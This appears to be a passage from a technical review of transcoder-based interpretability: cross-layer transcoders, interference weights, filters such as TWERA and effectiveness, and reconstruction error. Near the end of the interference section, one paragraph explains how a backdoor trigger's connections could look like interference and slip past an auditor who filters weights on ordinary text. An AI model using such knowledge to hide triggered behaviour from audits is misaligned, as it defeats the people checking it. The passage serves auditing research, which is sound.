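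Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs also beat per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, though not dramatically, when both had roughly the same number of parameters. The advantage may not extend to every kind of network. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), the two designs preserved an image model's performance about equally well when they replaced its MLPs.

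Skips improved these scores less than their reconstruction error would suggest. On GPT-2, per-layer transcoders with a skip had lower error than plain ones at the same sparsity, but their replacement scores were generally no better. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because the skip passes on errors from earlier layers. If 30% of a skip's input comes from earlier errors, 30% of its output is attributed to errors in the replacement score, but everything the skip reproduces still lowers the reconstruction error. On Llama 3.2 1B, the skip gave a modest advantage overall, but less than a CLT did.

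This leaves it unclear why CLTs help. If their cross-layer connections mainly captured layers passing information along linearly, skips should have provided much of the same benefit. Lindsey and colleagues list this as an open question.

### The Copenhagen–Denmark loop

Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the model should answer "Denmark". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this path with Copenhagen features in layer 1 that write directly to later layers. The shorter graph is easier to follow, and a missing feature in one middle layer can no longer interrupt the path.

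But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, which started a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder's graph does not contain this chain.

Suppose MLP 5 turns Copenhagen into Denmark and MLP 9 turns Denmark into more Copenhagen. A CLT can reproduce both outputs with one Copenhagen feature in layer 1 that has a decoder vector for each of the two layers. This works on ordinary text because Copenhagen reliably produces Denmark along the way. But if something suppressed Denmark after layer 5, the real MLP 9 would write less Copenhagen, while the CLT would write as much as before. Someone reading the CLT's weights would also conclude that MLP 9 maps Copenhagen to Copenhagen, and would miss the association from Denmark to Copenhagen that MLP 9 actually stores.

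Ameisen and colleagues count the example as a failure of the cross-layer transcoder only to the extent that the original model also contains the loop. They inferred the loop from per-layer transcoders, which are also approximations. Separate tests are needed to show whether either kind of transcoder computes its outputs the way the model does.

### What a layer stores and what the model does with it

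Per-layer transcoders are better than CLTs for finding out what a particular layer stores, because each per-layer feature's encoder and decoder vectors describe the input and output of the same MLP. A CLT's decoder vector for layer 9 describes part of what MLP 9 writes, but the matching encoder vector may describe the residual stream eight layers earlier.

The cross-layer transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK* had a budget of 360 active features per token, which training could distribute freely over the model's 36 layers. Layer 16 ended up with an average of 14.4 active features and the last layer with 0.9. Features from earlier layers supply part of the last MLP's output, so a list of the features that read their input at that layer would leave out much of what the MLP does.

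A skip connection makes a per-layer transcoder more accurate, but it carries an unknown share of the layer's computation, and that share is missing from the list of associations read from the features. A plain transcoder with a somewhat larger error could be better for making such a list, because everything it reproduces, apart from a constant, comes from its features.

CLTs are better for following what the model does with an association after retrieving it. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues' graph showed two main routes to "basketball". One went from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other went from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features for basketball, which promoted "basketball" and suppressed "football". Suppressing either the sport features or the Jordan features strongly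 affected the answer but affected the other group less, as expected if the routes are parallel.

Such a graph describes a single prompt. Researchers at Goodfire used CLTs to revisit how GPT-2 completes a war's end year, this time with a start year of 1711. According to Lindsey and colleagues, one feature was active only for start years ending in a number close to 11, where it suppressed smaller numbers and promoted larger ones. Other features promoted large numbers whatever the start year, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Recovering a general rule for "greater than" would require combining graphs from many start years. The weights between CLT features are fixed and apply to every prompt, but many of the largest weights are interference.

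### Tools and trained models in 2026

Anyone can now try these methods on open models without training a transcoder. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December, with transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained them both with and without a skip, so researchers could compare a layer's two feature lists to see which associations the skip absorbs. The release has CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The largest open CLT covered here, from *Cross-Layer TopK*, is for Qwen3-8B-Base and was released in November 2026. It leaves an average of 27% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained.

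*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that builds attribution graphs from either kind of transcoder and has handled models of up to 14 billion parameters. People can also use it on the Neuronpedia website without their own hardware or code. Ordinary transcoder graphs take attention as given, but Neuronpedia has since added graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include a readable replacement for attention.

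Training a new CLT takes more resources. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, for a CLT with 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and 3,844 hours for one with 5 million on Gemma 2 9B. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a training library and used it to train a CLT on Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, in 17 hours on eight H100s. They report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama explain 70% to 80% of the variance, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95.

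EleutherAI has tried to reduce the compute that skip transcoders need by building each encoder vector as the sum of two vectors, one from each of two shorter shared lists. Two lists of 1,000 vectors are enough for a million features. On SmolLM 2 135M, these transcoders were slightly more interpretable than ordinary skip transcoders and, at moderate sizes, could match their error with less training time. At larger sizes, the ordinary design did better.

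## Why can large weights between features be misleading?

Reading a network's associations from the largest virtual weights between its features can be misleading, because many of these weights connect features that seem unrelated. Ameisen and colleagues looked up the strongest connections of a game-name-promoting feature in their 18-layer model and found that many led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games. They attribute this to interference weights, which exist only because features share the dimensions of the residual stream and which are useless or harmful to the model.

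### Why better features don't remove interference

Interference would remain even if researchers found exactly the right features. Suppose $n$ features should each activate a different feature in a later layer. The ideal table of virtual weights has a single nonzero entry in every row and column, so its $n$ rows are linearly independent. The real table is the product of an $n \times d$ matrix and a $d \times n$ matrix, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the residual stream, so at most $d$ of its rows can be linearly independent. If $n$ is larger than $d$, the table must have other nonzero entries too, as in the example of three keys in two dimensions.

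Unrelated features can have large virtual weights by chance. Wang (2026) proves in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that the squared cosine similarity between randomly oriented directions averages exactly $1/d$. In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768, so a typical chance similarity has a magnitude of about 0.036. Much larger values would still occur because Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders have 24,576 features per layer. If all the vectors had length 1 and random directions, each feature would have virtual weights above 0.1 from about 69 unrelated features in any one earlier layer. The largest chance weight across all pairs of features in the two layers would be about 0.21.

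Two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Wang compared pairs of attention heads in seven models and found that 70% to 89% of the pairs were either much more or much less aligned than random directions would be. But he points out that weights show only which components can influence each other, not which ones do so on real text.

### Two definitions of interference

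Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways. One compares the network's virtual weights with ideal ones, roughly those it would have if it didn't need to squeeze its features into too few dimensions:

$$V_{ij} = V_{ij}^{\text{ideal}} + V_{ij}^{\text{interference}}$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$. This definition splits every weight into two parts. The other definition keeps each weight whole and looks at what happens to the network's loss (its prediction error) without it:

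$$\Delta L(V_{ij}) = L(\text{with } V_{ij} \text{ set to } 0) - L(\text{original})$$

If removing the weight raises the loss, the weight is real. If the loss falls or stays the same, the weight is interference.

The definitions of interference can disagree. In the three-key example, suppose each key should pass its strength to one feature. The ideal weight from key 1 to feature 3 is then zero, so the first formula counts the whole weight of −0.75 as interference. But when keys 1 and 2 are both fully active, feature 3 should receive 1, and it receives 0.75 with the stray weight and 1.5 without it. On that input, the stray weight partly corrects another weight that is too strong, so removing the stray weight raises the error from 0.25 to 0.5.

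Both definitions are impractical to apply to a whole large model. A transcoder with 10 million features has about 100 trillion pairs of features. Finding the ideal weights would mean storing and training a number for each pair, and measuring changes in loss would mean removing the weights one at a time.

### Why size doesn't separate the two

If interference weights were always small, a simple cut-off would remove them. To study when that fails, Olah and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a larger one whose connections they knew. The larger network computes

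$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

for 128 features, where $A$ holds the true connections and $v$ is a constant. The small network has to send the same 128 features through 16 dimensions. Only about 200 of the 16,384 entries in $A$ are nonzero, so almost every virtual weight in the small network ought to be zero.

In the trained network, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so any cut-off low enough to keep the weak real weights also kept strong interference weights. Olah and colleagues chose this set-up because they had seen a similar overlap in a one-layer language model, in the output weights of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. The toy network therefore shows how compression can produce the overlap, but not how common it is in large models.

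Another of their toy networks suggests why unrelated features can have especially large weights between them. It had two groups of 100 features, and only features from the same group were ever active together. Weights between the groups varied more than weights within a group, and some were strongly negative. This makes sense because reducing interference between features that never occur together does little to lower the training loss.

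Training the network twice is one way to tell real weights from interference weights. In a simpler toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. For a large language model, a second training run would be very expensive, and someone would also have to match the features from the two runs.

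Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, tried learning which weights to keep. They rebuilt the 128-feature network, although they had to freeze its first matrix to reproduce the earlier results reliably. Then they trained a score for every virtual weight by repeatedly keeping a random number of the highest-scoring weights and adjusting the scores to reduce the loss. These scores ranked the weights much better than size did. The network had a lower loss with some of the interference removed than with all its weights. The method accounts for how weights act together, which removing weights one at a time misses, but this test covered only the toy network.

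### Reweighting connections by co-activation

Ameisen and colleagues used a cheaper method on CLTs. For a CLT, the virtual weight is the product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the earlier feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between. They multiplied this weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. With $a_i$ and $a_j$ for the features' activations, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

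$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many tokens of text, and $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the later feature $j$ is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the average amount that feature $i$ contributes directly to feature $j$, counting only the tokens where $j$ is active.

Weak activations often have less to do with a feature's main meaning, so Ameisen and colleagues also defined a version that gives more weight to tokens where the later feature is strongly active. They called it target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

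$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\,a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Take a sample of 1,000 tokens in which the later feature has an activation of 10 on four tokens, 1 on ten tokens and 0 on the rest. Three earlier features connect to it:

| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | When it is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | never together with the later feature | 0 | 0 |
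| B | 0.5 | at strength 5 on the four strong tokens | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.5 | at strength 5 on four of the weak tokens | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Feature A has the largest virtual weight, but ERA and TWERA both discard it. ERA ranks B and C equally, while TWERA ranks B far above C because B is active when the later feature responds most strongly.

For the feature that promotes names of games, sorting connections by TWERA gave a list with many more interpretable ones. The list kept another feature for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee, and dropped many unrelated features. In a larger check, Ameisen and colleagues examined all the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest one-millionth of positive weights, a significant share connected features that were never active together. They consider this suggestive of interference but not proof, because a larger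 sample might include text where those connections matter.

They also tried restricting the features instead of reweighting the connections. They selected 2,931 features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most virtual weights among these features were easy to interpret. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 connected to features for sums ending in 5. On a narrow task like this one, virtual weights can be read without reweighting, but someone has to choose the task and run the model on it first.

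### What reweighting gives up

TWERA values depend on the text sample as well as the network. Ameisen and colleagues found that some tiny virtual weights had very high TWERA values because the features they connect were so often active together. The measure therefore promotes some connections that the weights alone would rank near the bottom, as well as removing large spurious ones. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that this limits its reliability as a weight-based method.

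ERA and TWERA can also miss inhibition. Suppose feature $i$ has a weight of −5 to feature $j$ and switches $j$ off whenever $i$ is active. The two are then never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both zero, as they would be for an unused connection, even though the weight correctly indicates strong inhibition.

The scores also reflect only the sampled inputs, unlike the weights. If a connection matters only after a rare phrase that isn't in the sample, both scores can be zero.

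### A small language model as 331 million weights

Co-activation shows whether a connection could have been used, but not whether it improved the model's predictions. Turner and colleagues measured the effect on predictions directly in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and output scores. The model has no normalisation, so each path is an exact product of matrices.

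Writing every connection separately made the model more than 100 times larger. The count includes 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions as inputs, and four attention heads:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output score | 21 million |
| Input to feature | 21 million |
| Feature to output score | 17 million |
| Input to output score through attention | 84 million |
| Input to feature through attention | 84 million |
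| Input to input, for deciding where heads attend | 105 million |
| Total | 331 million |

The clearest known example of interference in a trained language model is the weight from the token "IN" to the token "utions". It is the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token, yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. The model still correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". Because the weight connects an input token directly to an output token, it can't be the result of a badly chosen transcoder feature.

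### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To find out what a weight does, Turner and colleagues used two measures. Effectiveness estimates how far the model's predictions would move if the weight were missing, whether for better or worse. It approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ that adds to the score of output token $t$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_t(1 - p_t)\big]$$

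where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$. If the source is an input token, $s$ is 1 where that token occurs and 0 elsewhere.

The factor $p_t(1-p_t)$ explains why a large weight can have almost no effect. Suppose that after "IN", one token has a weight of 2 and a probability of 0.00001, and another has a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.2. The effectiveness of these weights per occurrence of "IN" is about 0.00002 and 0.08, respectively. The larger weight is 4,000 times less effective because the rest of the model makes its token very unlikely. The real weight to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the best weights from "IN".

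Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. For a weight to an output token, it is

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - p_t(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}(t \text{ comes next})\big]$$

With $w = 1$ and $p_t = 0.2$, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 when some other token comes next and raises it by 0.865 when token $t$ does. The weight therefore helps overall if $t$ comes next more than 13.5% of the time. "utions" never follows "IN", so its positive weight slightly increases the loss every time "IN" appears.

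When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top of the list. "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top entries were also upper-case continuations that sounded plausible.

Some features had readable weights without sorting. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights to pieces of Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness ranked the Arabic weights lower but left other harmful weights among the helpful ones.

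The same pattern appeared in a sample of 1,111 weights from the whole model. The most effective weights were all helpful, and within each type of connection, the best had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Among moderately effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed. Effectiveness is therefore good for finding the most important connections, but not for listing all the real ones.

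### How many weights can go

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Share removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Guessing every token with equal probability would give a loss of 8.32 nats, and the original model has a loss of 3.38 nats. Removing 85% of the weights lost about 1.4% of the model's improvement over guessing. Removing 99% made the predictions much worse, even though slightly more weights remained than the original model has parameters.

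Ranking by effectiveness worked far better than ranking by size, but 50 million connections are still too many to read. To see whether a better filter could leave fewer, Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights. On average, 47.6% of them improved the model's predictions. If the sample is representative, the whole model has more than 150 million helpful weights, though many have only a tiny effect.

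A less strict standard gives a smaller number. An estimated 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. But that 2.43% is still about 8 million of the 331 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. Measuring every weight's helpfulness would take a lot of computation, even in this small model.

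### A better filter or a better basis

Turner and colleagues conclude that better filtering alone is unlikely to make the model readable. They think the larger problem is the basis, the set of units whose connections they measured. The same computation can need many weights in one basis and few in another.

For example, suppose 1,000 tokens end a word, and each of them makes 1,000 tokens that begin a word more likely. Listing these connections token by token takes a million weights. A filter that removes interference would keep them all, because each one is helpful. With one unit for "a word has ended" and another for "a new word begins", the same rule takes only 2,001 weights: 1,000 into the first unit, one between the units, and 1,000 out of the second.

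The sample supports the view that interference isn't the main obstacle. The total harm from the harmful weights was only about 8% of the total benefit from the helpful ones. Even a perfect filter for interference would leave a very long list of connections, because so many of them are useful.

Another filter might do much better. Given the 2.43% estimate, a much shorter list than the 15% kept in the pruning test may be possible if losing a tenth of the helpfulness is acceptable. Turner and colleagues also say that several features in their transcoder had mixed meanings, so part of the excess may come from that transcoder. They studied only one model, and its loss was still falling when training stopped.

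### Training for fewer connections

Researchers can train features to have few connections instead of filtering the connections afterwards. Dunefsky tried this while developing transcoders. He trained a transcoder with an extra penalty on the virtual weights between its features and those of an existing sparse autoencoder for an MLP's output. The transcoder features often had several unrelated meanings, and the connections looked strange. He paused the work, though he thought further changes might make it succeed.

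Drori (2025), in *Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders*, went further by learning which connections to delete. He trained CLTs for the MLPs and sparse autoencoders for the attention layers of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Training could turn each virtual weight on or off, with the same setting for every input, and a penalty favoured turning off as many as possible. The features also had to reproduce the original model's activations with all connections on, as usual, so that the sparse version would not learn a different computation.

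The error fell when Drori allowed more connections, but it stayed high even with every switch on, because each layer received the errors of the layers before it. Many features also stopped activating during training. This also happened in ordinary transcoders trained the same way, so sparse connections probably weren't the main cause. With a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections made sense, but Drori doubted that they revealed much more than the largest virtual weights of ordinary transcoders would. He expected clear gains only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

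Getting down to 20 may require different features. If a later feature responds to animals, and the transcoder has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, the later feature needs a connection from each. If the transcoder had a single "animal" feature instead, the later feature would need only one connection. Turner and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with the choice of basis. Storing a switch for every pair of features also takes too much memory for large models, although Drori suggested keeping switches only for pairs that are often active together.

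In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained each layer's features to predict which features would be active in the next layer. They measured the share of a feature's total connection strength to the next layer that came from its five strongest connections. In GPT-2 small, this share was 49.5% for their method, 31.5% for a CLT and 26.8% for ordinary transcoders. Their method also had the highest share in the seven other models they tested.

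They warn that this measure overlaps with what they trained the features to do, so it doesn't show that the connections are easier to understand. The percentages are also surprisingly high. If all encoder vectors had the same length and unrelated features overlapped only by chance, five perfect connections would make up less than 2% of the total because there are thousands of weak ones. Most of the encoder vectors may be short, or many may point in similar directions. The concentration could then partly reflect the vectors' lengths and arrangement rather than a lack of interference.

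### Can interference be ignored?

Interference weights affect what the network computes. For example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" slightly changes the model's predictions every time "IN" appears. A description of the model that leaves out this weight is therefore slightly wrong, though whether the error matters depends on what the description is for.

Olah and colleagues think it is probably safe to ignore interference when checking what a model has learned to do, because training didn't favour the connections that interference creates. But they are not fully convinced, and they suggest that whether we can understand a whole network from its weights may depend on this question.

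The main reason for doubt is that unusual inputs could combine many weak connections. In the GPT-2 calculation, about 69 unrelated features each had a chance weight above 0.1 to the same later feature. If all 69 were active at strength 1, they would add between 7 and 8 to its input, compared with 1 from a single perfectly aligned feature. Ordinary text is unlikely to activate such a set at once, but someone could search for an input that does. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples (inputs altered, often only slightly, to make a network fail).

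Filtering can also hide connections that training favoured. Suppose someone trains a model to misbehave after a secret phrase, and an auditor who doesn't know the phrase scores the model's connections on ordinary text. The connections that respond to the phrase may never be used in that text, so they would look like interference. Scoring them on the original training data could show that they are helpful, but an auditor often won't have that data. The unfiltered weights are therefore safer to rely on when looking for hidden behaviour, even though most of their connections are of no interest.

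## What does reconstruction error leave hidden?

A transcoder's weights describe only the part of an MLP that the transcoder has learned to imitate. Anything else the MLP does has no feature and therefore no virtual weights, so even a complete table of connections would omit it. Researchers measure this missing part by reconstruction error, which is averaged over many tokens, so it can be small even when a very large number of rare associations are missing.

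### How rare facts disappear into an average

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If $y_t$ is the MLP's output at token $t$, $\hat y_t$ is the transcoder's output there, and $\bar y$ is the MLP's average output, then

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|y_t - \hat y_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|y_t - \bar y\|^2}$$

A perfect copy scores 0, and a copy that always gives the average output scores 1. A worse copy can score above 1, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found when they kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B without correcting the output. Ameisen and colleagues report that, on a similar measure, their largest CLTs scored about 11.5% for their 18-layer model, with an average of 88 features active per token, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average of 235.

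Suppose a fact matters at one token in ten million and the transcoder misses it entirely. If the squared error at that token equals the average variance, the fact adds one ten-millionth to the FVU. Other facts of the same kind add up as follows:

| Facts missed | Added to the FVU |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 |

A million missing facts would therefore account for most of an 11.5% error. But small errors on common tokens could produce the same figure even if no facts were missing. If commas make up 5% of the tokens, an error at each comma equal to 2% of the average variance adds as much to the FVU as 10,000 missing facts.

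The table also assumes that when the transcoder misses a fact, it gets the layer's whole output wrong at that token. A fact is usually only part of that output. If missing a fact causes an error of a tenth of the average variance, the transcoder can miss ten times as many facts at the same FVU.

Training has the same weakness, because transcoders learn by reducing this average. A feature that removes 0.1% of the average variance at every comma lowers the FVU 500 times as much as a feature that reconstructs the rare fact exactly. When the number of features is limited, training will favour the comma feature over the one for the rare fact.

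A transcoder's training data also contains few examples of rare facts. A fact that appears once every ten million tokens would appear about six times in the 60 million tokens Dunefsky and colleagues used for training, and about 30 times in the 300 million tokens Draye and colleagues used to train their Llama CLT. To save disk space, their library can round the stored activations to 8-bit numbers, which introduces an error of 12.5% before training begins.

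Test samples can be too small to reveal that a transcoder has lost a rare fact. Dunefsky and colleagues tested their transcoders on 3.2 million tokens, and a fact that comes up once every ten million tokens has only a 27% chance of appearing in a sample of that size.

Measuring the model's predictions instead of the MLP's output doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the original model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, and the model with a transcoder gives it 0.1%. The loss at that token rises by 6.8 nats, but if this happened for 10,000 facts, the average loss would rise by only 0.007 nats. When Paulo and colleagues replaced a single layer with a transcoder, the loss typically rose by about 1%, or 0.03 nats for a model with a loss of 3 nats. Losing 10,000 facts could account for less than a quarter of that increase.

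### Could a dictionary list everything?

A bigger transcoder would miss less, and estimates of how much a language model can store give a rough upper limit on how big one would have to be to give every stored fact its own feature. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on synthetic biographies and found that they could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) measured capacity with random strings, which contain no patterns to generalise from, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter.

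Picking one answer out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 16 billion bits, enough for 1.6 billion such answers. The CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base in *Cross-Layer TopK* has 1.2 million features in total. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* used wider per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 8B, which have 5.9 million.

The figure of 1.6 billion facts is an upper limit, since the model also has to store grammar and skills, and many of its parameters are in attention layers and embeddings. But even if facts used only 1% of that capacity, the model would store 16 million of them, nearly three times the number of features in the per-layer transcoders. Given how much nonlinear MLPs can store, there is no obvious reason the model's MLP layers could not hold that many.

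A transcoder with fewer features than facts may still cover every fact, because several features can combine to produce one answer. A Michael Jordan feature could promote "basketball", "Chicago" and "1963", while a second feature, active on questions about sport, promotes the names of all sports. Both features promote "basketball", so it scores highest. With 1,000 features for people and 10 for relations, a transcoder could cover up to 10,000 facts. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the Michael Jordan prompt had two parallel routes much like these.

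But such a transcoder is harder to read. Its weights link Jordan to several answers at once, and the reader has to work out which other features determine the right one. The list would be short, but no line in it would contain only the fact that Jordan played basketball.

Transcoders are limited by the requirement that few features be active at once and by what they learn in training, not by storage space. A transcoder for one layer of Qwen-3 8B has about 1.3 billion weights in its encoder and decoder, more than five times as many as an average block of the model, including attention.

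Making a transcoder wider may not produce many more entries that one can rely on. For several widths, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, identical except for their random starting weights. They then counted how many features in one had a close match in the other, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder vectors:

| Features in the transcoder | Features with a match | Share of all activations |
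|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 13.7% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of matched features. At the largest width, nearly half of the matched features were close copies of single neurons, which can be read without a transcoder. The MLP has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, so the million-feature transcoder found about as many repeatable features as the layer has neurons when counted this way.

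A feature that appears in only one training run can still respond to a real pattern. The two runs may have divided the same behaviour in different ways, and a match just below 0.7 doesn't count. But a second run would produce a largely different list of features, which is a problem for anyone who wants a definitive list of what a layer stores.

Some of the difference comes from the starting weights. In TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors of features that didn't copy a neuron still pointed partly in their random initial directions after training, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Part of what one would read from those vectors is therefore left over from random initialization. Most active features in a JumpReLU transcoder moved much further from their initial directions, so this effect depends on the type of transcoder.

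### How common a concept has to be

Researchers have mostly studied the effect of rarity in sparse autoencoders, which face the same competition for a limited number of features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from bird photographs that people had labelled with details such as the colour of the underparts. Very few of the birds had purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for the feature that best matched this label showed them. The paper attributes this failure to the autoencoder having seen too few examples to learn a feature for purple underparts.

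For language models, the best-known evidence comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for features representing concepts that a single word names unambiguously. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text similar to the training data. They concluded that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with roughly a billion live features (features that are active at least occasionally).

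By the same rule, the one-in-ten-million fact would need about ten million live features. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, so it might barely have one for this fact, but it probably wouldn't have one for a fact ten times rarer. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, learning ten times as many features also takes ten times as much training text.

A rule of this form would follow if concepts obey Zipf's law, as words roughly do. Under that law, the thousandth most common item is about half as frequent as the five-hundredth. If a dictionary fills up with the most common concepts first, doubling its size reaches concepts about half as common, so new entries lower the average error by less and less as the dictionary grows.

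Templeton and colleagues point out that several related features can together represent a concept that has no feature of its own, so the concept isn't necessarily missing from the reconstruction. They also couldn't tell whether a concept lacks a feature because it was rare in the autoencoder's training text or because it was rare in the model's training text, in which case the model may represent it only weakly. The two kinds of text were too similar to distinguish these explanations.

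If rarity in the autoencoder's training text is the main problem, researchers can fix it for a chosen subject by training on text about that subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) did this for medicine by training autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text, where they had smaller errors than Gemma Scope's general-purpose autoencoders. A specialised transcoder might likewise recover more medical associations, but researchers have to choose the subject first, so this does little to find associations that nobody suspects.

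### What the error contains

Researchers can compute the error exactly on any one prompt by running the MLP and the transcoder on the same input and subtracting one output from the other. Attribution graphs include this difference as error nodes. These nodes affect later features but have no inputs, so researchers can't trace a behaviour back past them.

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, error nodes hid nearly everything of interest. They asked Haiku to write a macro that searches for passwords, with the letters of the request scrambled and the capitals mixed up, and Haiku refused. On the tokens of the scrambled words, almost all the nodes in the graph were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the input to the features related to refusal. They suggest that the CLT did badly because the prompt was so unlike its training text.

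An FVU computed on ordinary text doesn't measure how well the transcoder's weights describe the model on a scrambled request or a secret trigger phrase. Reading the weights doesn't show where the transcoder fails to match the model either. A graph for one prompt has error nodes that mark where something is missing, but a table of virtual weights has none, because the error is defined only for a given input.

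Researchers call this unexplained part dark matter, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that they have used the term for several different quantities. The review distinguishes two sources of error. The model may contain structure that a sparse dictionary for one layer can't represent well, such as patterns that involve many directions at once, or the dictionary may fit badly, in which case better training would help.

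To separate these, researchers have checked how much of an autoencoder's error they can predict from the activation it was trying to rebuild. Write the activation as $x$, the reconstruction as $\hat x$, and fit

$$x - \hat x \approx A x + c$$

with one matrix $A$ and one vector $c$ for all inputs. A missing feature could leave a trace of this kind. If a model represents a concept along a direction $f$ and the autoencoder has no feature for it, the part of $x$ that lies along $f$ ends up in the error, and a matrix can pick it out. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that about half of the error was linearly predictable in this way.

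*Resurrecting the Salmon* applied the same test to its medical autoencoders. Their error was smaller and less predictable than Gemma Scope's. The study interprets this to mean that the general-purpose autoencoders missed linear features they could have represented, while the medical ones captured most of those features and left mainly nonlinear structure in the error.

Missing features are a plausible explanation for predictable error, but not the only one. Suppose an autoencoder finds every feature but makes each reconstruction 10% too short. The error is then $0.1x$, which is perfectly predictable even though no feature is missing. An L1 penalty causes similar shrinkage. The test roughly indicates how much of the error better training might remove, but it doesn't measure how many concepts are hidden in it.

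These results are for autoencoders, but skip connections provide similar evidence for transcoders. Paulo and colleagues added a skip connection to transcoders for Pythia-160M. In the layer where this lowered the FVU most, the FVU fell by roughly half, so an affine map could capture about half of what the plain transcoder had missed. Neither the features nor the skip connection captured the rest.

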